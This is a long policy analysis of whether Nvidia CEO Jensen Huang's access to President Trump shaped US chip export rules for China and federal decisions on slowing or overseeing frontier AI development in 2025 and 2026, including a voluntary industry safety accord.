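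On this occasion Trump seemed ready to give Huang what he wanted, but other people stopped him. One of them was Lutnick, one of Huang's main contacts, so even a friendly official can evidently still oppose what Huang wants.

### Two wins in December 2025

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored it, and the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia and the White House, where David Sacks was still the AI adviser, lobbied against it. Amazon and Microsoft, which would have been offered chips before Chinese customers, supported it.

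Congressional leaders left the act out. Huang called that decision wise on 3 December, when he was in Washington to see Trump and Republican senators. The leaders had nearly decided by then, so that day's meetings had little effect on the decision. The earlier lobbying may have mattered more, but Congress made this decision, so Huang's friendship with Trump could have affected it only indirectly.

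On 8 December, five days after seeing Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, which made the payment look less like a tax on exports. By the measure used in US export rules, the H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. The easing followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to a Reuters article that Ya Libnan reprinted as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) goes further and describes the arrangement as brokered by Huang and Trump.

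Members of both parties objected. Four days before the announcement, Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Chris Coons had introduced a bill to block such sales for thirty months. But Sacks sided with Huang, and the H200 was a natural compromise for an administration that had just refused to allow Blackwell sales.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026 and attached conditions. According to the Federal Register (2026), Nvidia could ship China and Macau at most half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers, and production for China could not take factory capacity away from American orders. An outside laboratory had to test every shipment. These terms gave American buyers some of the priority they would have had under the GAIN AI Act, which Huang's opponents had failed to get through Congress. The rule also covered AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

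### What Nvidia sold

The permission brought in little money at first. Caixin reported that a Commerce official described deliveries as very limited in mid-July. In late August, Nvidia still forecast no revenue from them, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. The government's 25% share would be $600 million.

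For Chinese labs, $2.4 billion of chips is a lot. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. Elon Musk's xAI opened one of the world's largest training clusters in 2024 with 100,000 chips of the same generation. Several Chinese buyers probably shared the shipments, so perhaps no single lab received that many.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia probably had the permission it needed, since *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported on documents showing that the administration had approved huge sales to Chinese companies. Caixin thought the new management was more cautious about China than Huang had been.

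### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, say, and training its model over the internet. Under the new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters in China or a Chinese parent.

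"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's computing power. An H200 has roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of them. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of Biden's diffusion rule, which BIS stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

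BIS released the rule on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned. The rule is too detailed to have been written in four days, so work on it must have begun before he left, and he may have been delaying its release. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls it "long-awaited". Controls had also been tightening while Huang was in charge. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are, need a licence for these chips.

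The scandal around Huang may have done more to bring about the new rule than his absence did. He had an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A few days later, BIS (2026) announced the rule and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, so Lutnick's Commerce Department had apparently lost control of its own regulation. Trump told reporters that he understood both sides.

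Huang got his job back a week after the rule came out, and the rule is still in force.

### The defence bill

Nvidia now faces a second attempt to use the annual defence bill to limit its sales. In July Banks got a new proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that two related measures went in with it. Together the measures would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, require location tracking on some chips, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

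In September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get these provisions removed or weakened (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act the same way and won, but this time it seems to be failing. On 3 December, the day Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that the bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least eighteen months.

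Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December. Trump could veto it, but he wants the military spending in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that at least a couple of the measures had up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. If he is right, Huang's closeness to Trump may have hurt Nvidia, because Trump would be giving up Nvidia sales to keep Huang in his job.

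### Do sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that America gains if the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. This is the first principle in his written statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The reasoning is that developers write their software for a particular kind of chip and find it expensive to switch. If Chinese developers couldn't buy from Nvidia, they would write for Huawei's chips, and Huawei would use the income to improve them and might later win customers in other countries.

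Critics reply that China gets the computing power immediately, while America's leverage over China may never be useful. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. At the December hearing, Warren accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits by endangering national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology.

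Each side can point to China's behaviour. When Washington allowed the H20 again, Beijing told companies not to buy it, which suggests that China wants to avoid depending on American chips. But Chinese companies later bought $2.4 billion worth of better chips, and Huang conceded to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The smuggling suggests that Chinese buyers can't easily replace these chips at home. So Huang is probably right that Chinese developers still want American chips, and the critics are probably right that the chips help them.

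How much Nvidia's sales add to China's chip supply depends largely on how many chips China could make for itself. If Nvidia sells China 100,000 chips and Chinese factories would otherwise have made the equivalent of 80,000 more, the sale adds only 20,000 to China's total. If the factories are already at full capacity, it adds all 100,000. The second case seems closer to the truth for the next year or two, because American controls also limit the equipment those factories can buy. Huang's argument is stronger over a decade, because Huawei could catch up in that time if it were protected from Nvidia's competition.

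Neither side's argument is mainly about how fast AI advances worldwide. While chips are scarce, a chip sold to China is often one that another buyer doesn't get, so these sales speed up Chinese AI more clearly than they speed up AI in general. But a closer race could also make American labs less willing to wait.

### Wins and defeats

| Decision | Result for Nvidia | Who else wanted that result |
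|---|---|---|
| Licence required for the H20, April 2025 | Defeat | Opponents of chip sales to China |
| Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 | Win | Much of the industry, US allies |
| H20 allowed, July and August 2025 | Win, for 15% of revenue | Sacks, trade negotiators |
| No Blackwell sales, autumn 2025 | Defeat | Rubio, Greer, Lutnick |
| GAIN AI Act dropped, December 2025 | Win | Sacks |
| H200 allowed, December 2025 | Win, for 25% of proceeds | Sacks |
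| Limits on remote use, November 2026 | Defeat | Treasury, National Security Council, many in Congress |

Nvidia has won four times and lost three times on US chip export rules, and the defence bill may soon bring a fourth loss. If Huang controlled Trump's export policy, Nvidia would have done better and wouldn't have had to pay for two of its wins.

The timing supports the theory that Huang has influence more strongly. The promise of H20 licences, the licences themselves and the H200 announcement all came within five days of a meeting between the two men. If about a quarter of all days fell that soon after a meeting, there would be only about a 1.6% chance of three randomly dated decisions all falling on such days. But the dates weren't random, because Huang had good reason to go to Washington when a decision was close, and the H20 promise and the licences were two stages of one decision.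 The Mar-a-Lago dinner in April also came less than a week before a decision that went against him.

Huang probably made the difference in the H20 and H200 decisions, and he got a somewhat better price for the H20. But none of his wins came against a united administration. Trump's advisers were divided over both chips, with Sacks or the trade negotiators in favor of each decision, and Huang lost on Blackwell when senior cabinet members opposed him.

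Money may have helped him do this. YAC News' *Trump's Nvidia stock trades and China AI chip approvals face congressional investigation* (2026) reported that Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards Trump's ballroom, and that Trump's accounts traded Nvidia shares while he was approving its sales. AMD got similar terms for its chips, but this is only weak evidence against a personal favour to Huang, because a rule that let Nvidia sell to China and stopped AMD would have been hard to defend. Lutnick may be able to explain more. The Senate committee wants to question him on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he refuses.

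### Exports and safety

Huang's record on exports shows that he can sometimes get Trump to change a policy. That makes it more believable that he could do so on AI safety, but it doesn't show that he has. When Huang asks for an export licence, he is negotiating over sales of his own product, and Trump can take a share of the money, such as 15%, or use the permission in a deal with Xi. A decision not to test frontier models produces no sales revenue for Trump to take a share of.

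The government was already restricting chip sales, so Huang had to persuade it to change its policy, and people could see when he succeeded. But federal law doesn't require labs to get approval before they release a frontier model. To keep it that way, Huang only needs Trump not to act, and Trump might well not act even without Huang's influence.

Huang's opponents on exports do not all want to slow AI. Warren wants to rein in its development, but Scott told the hearing that someone would win the race to control machine intelligence and that losing was not an option. For that reason, he could vote both to keep Nvidia's chips out of China and against any rule that delayed American labs.

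## Has Huang's access kept the US government from slowing AI?

Between January 2025 and Hinton's interview in September 2026, Trump's administration scrapped rules and helped the labs build faster, but it also took action that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. If Huang's access explains why the government won't slow AI, we should see signs of it in who pressed for these decisions and when.

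### Decisions that sped AI up

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. The repeal probably didn't speed up AI much, because the order had never made labs wait for permission, but the government was left knowing less about what labs were building. Huang has no documented role in the repeal. The Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, and Huang says his relationship with Trump began in 2025.

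The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 did more to keep the government from slowing AI. Fortune (2025) reports that the plan was produced by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist on the White House staff. At the launch, Vice President JD Vance warned against regulating "ourselves to death". Trump signed three accompanying orders, which the law firm Akin Gump describes in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. One speeds up data-centre construction, one promotes exports of American AI, and one tells agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral. Of the three, the data-centre order does most to help labs train larger models.

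Huang was in the audience that day, and Nvidia stood to gain from more data centres and more exports. But much of the plan was conventional. The House Science Committee (2026) noted that the plan matched many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier House report, which the Democrat Ted Lieu helped to release. The matching recommendations included more evaluation of AI systems.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration disliked. Huang had met Trump on 3 December, eight days before the signing, and told reporters that day that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. But Trump had already called for a single federal standard in November, and a draft of the order had leaked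 that month, so he can't have got the idea from that meeting. At most, Huang encouraged him to go through with it. Sacks and Krishnan were also pushing for preemption, with help from Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

A week after the order, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI were among 24 technology companies that met officials to discuss getting the Energy Department and science agencies to adopt AI (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*). When Trump named Huang to his advisory council in March 2026, he left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). Musk and Altman were two of the men who called for a slowdown six months later.

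### The lab that the government slowed down

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on Anthropic. Until then the main targets of such controls in AI had been chips. Axios reported that the move in effect created a licensing regime, which could later cover other labs, and that the dispute led to the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. That counts as slowing AI, at least for a while. (Anthropic has since released newer versions, including Fable 5.2.)

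Other people's access mattered in this case. Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, listened to him. Axios' list of the people running AI policy that month includes Bessent and Wiles, but not Huang.

Parts of the administration disliked Anthropic, which weakens the episode as evidence that the government is willing to slow AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had openly expressed disdain for the company. A government may restrict a company it dislikes and still refuse to restrict the industry. But Huang had a financial reason to object to the controls, since Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic. Either he didn't object, or he objected and failed to prevent them.

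Under an order of 2 June, the administration also drew up a framework that lets labs submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. Goryachev (2026) wrote in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that labs would get protection for their intellectual property in return. Officials went over the finished version with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in early August. Schwartz and Palazzolo had reported the planned meeting in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*.

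This resembles the approval process Hinton wants, but participation is voluntary. Labs that take part may not be delayed, because they can hand over a model while their own staff finish testing it. Nvidia was not among the four companies at the August review, though it had just joined an industry security alliance with Microsoft and 38 other firms.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after the NDTV summary appeared, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI and signed an order that day telling federal agencies to do the same. The accord therefore covers today's frontier models as well as any future system that outperforms people.

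Mascellino (2026) described the accord's four layers of controls in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor what they can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. This includes watching for cyber, biological and chemical risks and making sure that models don't hack into other systems. A separate internal team should check that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the faults it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should hear from all these people and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

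The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House lunch, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

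The AI "constitution" is entirely voluntary, and its original text had no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation, adopted in response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

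The pledge was Zuckerberg's idea, which Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, the week before at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. According to Stan's summary of the reporting by Semafor and Politico, Zuckerberg talked to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, then circulated a draft, and Huang helped win over the other guests. Two of Politico's five sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. At the lunch, Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left.

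One part of the text does recall Huang's comparison of safety auditors to financial auditors, since internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them are the usual arrangement in corporate finance. But Zuckerberg and Pichai run listed companies and know that arrangement just as well, and Amodei had also proposed independent evaluators.

Whether the accord could slow AI development depends on what a lab does when its controls reveal a fault. Someone is supposed to fix the fault, but the lab doesn't have to stop training in the meantime. If a lab that releases a model every 120 days started waiting 20 days for an audit each time, it would release one every 140 days, or about 14% fewer a year. The delay could disappear if the auditors worked alongside the engineers.

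The accord goes further than Hinton's approval process in one respect. Companies are supposed to monitor models during training, so the controls should cover models that a lab never releases.

Biden had also relied on promises. The White House (2024) announced that fifteen companies had made voluntary commitments in 2023 and that Apple had since joined them. The fifteen, including Nvidia, had already promised outside testing before release. The 2026 deal adds monitoring during training and a board committee, but Huang's signature on it doesn't show that he changed his mind. Biden also followed the voluntary commitments with an order that required reports from the labs. Trump made clear on the morning of the 2026 signing that he planned nothing similar. *Read the deal* by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quotes him as saying "I will never stifle the growth" of AI.

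### What has happened under the accord

Trump first talked about a board of about ten people to oversee the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 4 October he announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who reports to Trump and Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members, who are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance and Bessent. All six hold government jobs. Trump's announcement put American leadership in AI ahead of protecting the public.

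Ferguson's presence could matter because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so when companies broke their own privacy promises. It might treat a broken safety promise the same way, although the accord may be too vague for that, and Ferguson would have to want to bring the case.

The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which expires in February 2027. It told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton may also let the companies set up a body to write and enforce their own safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). American stockbrokers have long had such a body, and Clayton used to run the agency that supervises it. Vinh Nguyen,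 a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but only if the government and others take part.

Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the six companies in the accord are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. This is progress on the checks that Huang, Amodei and Hinton all say they want, but the companies still hire their own auditors, and no lab has to wait for an audit before training its next model.

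### Other reasons to leave AI alone

Trump may not have needed Huang to talk him out of a slowdown, since he disliked Biden's AI rules before he and Huang became friends. But his view of AI itself has changed. In a television interview in February 2024 he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", though he was talking mainly about fake videos and didn't necessarily fear that AI would escape human control. He later called the danger a "hoax". Between those remarks he got to know Huang, but he also got to know Sacks and won an election with a lot of help from technology investors, so Huang is only one of several possible causes of the change.

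Sacks is probably the strongest rival explanation, because reporters have documented what he wrote and promoted. The timing also fits this explanation. He left his White House job in early 2026, and in June the administration ordered its testing framework and put controls on Anthropic. Huang was gaining access during those months. He joined the advisory council in March and flew to China with Trump. The new restrictions are therefore easier to explain if Sacks, rather than Huang, had been the main obstacle. But the models had also become more dangerous by then, which could by itself explain the restrictions.

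Competition with China gives Trump another reason not to slow AI. On the day of the accord he said that the AI race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump was reluctant to go further while America was leading, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" Competition can't be the whole explanation, because he also let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a share of the money, which a president who cared only about staying ahead would not have done.

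Trump also has an economic reason not to slow AI. Rugaber and colleagues wrote that spending on data centres had accelerated the economy and lifted the stock market, which encouraged richer Americans to spend more. Any president would hesitate to interrupt that, especially a few weeks before midterm elections. Huang could still matter by telling Trump how much a slowdown would cost, but Trump would learn much the same from the share prices on the news.

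Political money is harder to assess. Meta, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to a critic on the news-summary site Improve the News. Since all three gave the same amount, the gifts can't explain why Trump would favour Huang. Larger sums go to Congress. In August 2025 Brockman, investors at Andreessen Horowitz and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. The group gives members of both parties a reason not to regulate AI, regardless of who influences Trump.

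### Pressure to slow down

The labs' own requests should have been hard for Trump to ignore, since they came from the companies he would have had to regulate. But the most prominent one came from Amodei, whom Basu called a "MAGA bogeyman", and it may even have made Trump less willing to listen. Altman tried a different approach, in which a lab slows itself down without help from Washington. The day before the accord, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and he told CNBC that pacing its progress sometimes meant "not training a model".

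Hinton warned members of Congress at a closed briefing that Congress could lose control if it failed to put safeguards in place within a year, the Korean news site NewsTomato reported on 24 September. Because the briefing was closed, it is difficult to judge what effect he had. More than 20 members had by then demanded more regulation, according to The News International, but they did so after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so their demands can't be attributed to Hinton.

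Some of the pressure comes from Trump's own party. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from his budget bill, after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against the ban. That September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment. The bill is close to what Hinton proposes and, unlike the White House framework, would be compulsory.

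The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). As the headline suggests, critics think the list of traits would cover existing models. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the process Hinton fears most and leave most current uses of AI alone.

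Trump responded publicly that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (high IQ!) PRESIDENT". Huang is more moderate. NewsTomato summarised his position as support for rules on specific products and risks, which is compatible with at least parts of some of the testing bills.

### What can happen without the president

If Trump vetoed a bill to slow AI and every member voted, Congress would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override him, so 146 representatives or 34 senators could uphold the veto. Johnson may be a more immediate obstacle because, as Speaker, he largely decides which bills reach the House floor. A majority of the House can force a vote by signing a petition, but members of the Speaker's party are usually reluctant to sign. It is easier to attach a measure to a bill the president needs, as opponents of chip sales are trying to do with the defence bill. Sponsors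 will have to start again with any bill that hasn't passed by early January.

States can act without Congress. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Such a law can change what a lab does everywhere, since training a separate frontier model for California would be impractical. Trump's order can't cancel state laws, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law, and there is little federal AI law for it to conflict with. States and local governments can also refuse permits for data centres. Rugaber and colleagues described opposition to data centres from both parties, and Trump told reporters that companies would build the centres abroad if the opposition continued.

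A court could in principle stop a company directly. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, asking a judge to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Judges are usually reluctant to halt a whole industry over harm that hasn't happened yet. A suit for damages after an incident would have better prospects, and the threat of one might make labs more careful.

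Huang's access to Trump matters most for executive orders, vetoes and how hard the Justice Department fights state laws. It is of little use against a state legislature or a judge.

### What the three tests show

| Decision | Effect on the pace of AI | Who pressed for it | Huang's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Slightly faster, if anything | Trump's party | None |
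| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Faster | Sacks, Krishnan | In the audience at the launch |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Faster, if it works | Sacks, Krishnan, Baasch | Criticised state rules in public, saw Trump eight days before |
| Controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Slower for a time | Lutnick | None |
| Voluntary testing framework, August 2026 | Little change | Unclear | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Little change so far | Zuckerberg, Johnson | Gathered support, reportedly helped with the text |
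| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Little change so far | Trump | None |

The best evidence of influence would be Trump dropping a plan to slow AI soon after talking to Huang, but none of these decisions fits that description. In September, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to signing an accord on safety audits in about two weeks, and Huang was in touch with him at the start and end of that period. But Trump moved towards more checks on the labs, so if Huang caused the change, he used his influence to get a mild safety measure.

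Using the invented percentages from earlier, someone who was 50% confident that Huang had influence would drop to about 46% after learning that he and Trump agree and that a thorough search had found no reversal in Huang's favour. A fair estimate would be slightly higher, because nobody can search private phone calls thoroughly, so the person would have learned very little about Huang's influence.

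Most of the people around Trump, including Vance, Sacks, Krishnan and Baasch, opposed heavy regulation, as Huang did. The Action Plan and the order against state laws would therefore very likely have happened without Huang, and they show only that the administration agreed with him. On chips, however, Trump's advisers were divided, and Huang's support could decide the outcome.

Huang's defeats on safety are also hard to count, because nobody has reported a request that Trump refused. The controls on Anthropic may have been a defeat. If anything, Trump's enthusiasm for the phrase "super intelligence" shows him influencing Huang, who was soon calling data centres "superintelligence factories" (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'* (2026)).

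The accord is the only safety decision where Huang's influence is well supported, but the reports mostly describe him trying to persuade the other executives and working on the text. Trump had vowed that morning not to restrict AI, so the most likely alternative to the accord was no federal action. If so, Huang helped make the government's policy slightly stricter.

The accord could still keep Congress from slowing AI. Lawmakers who don't want to vote on a compulsory testing bill can now say that the labs have already agreed to audits. Johnson, who can keep such a bill off the floor, was there when Zuckerberg came up with the idea. There is no evidence yet that Johnson has used the accord in this way. If he does, Huang will have helped block a law without having to change Trump's mind.
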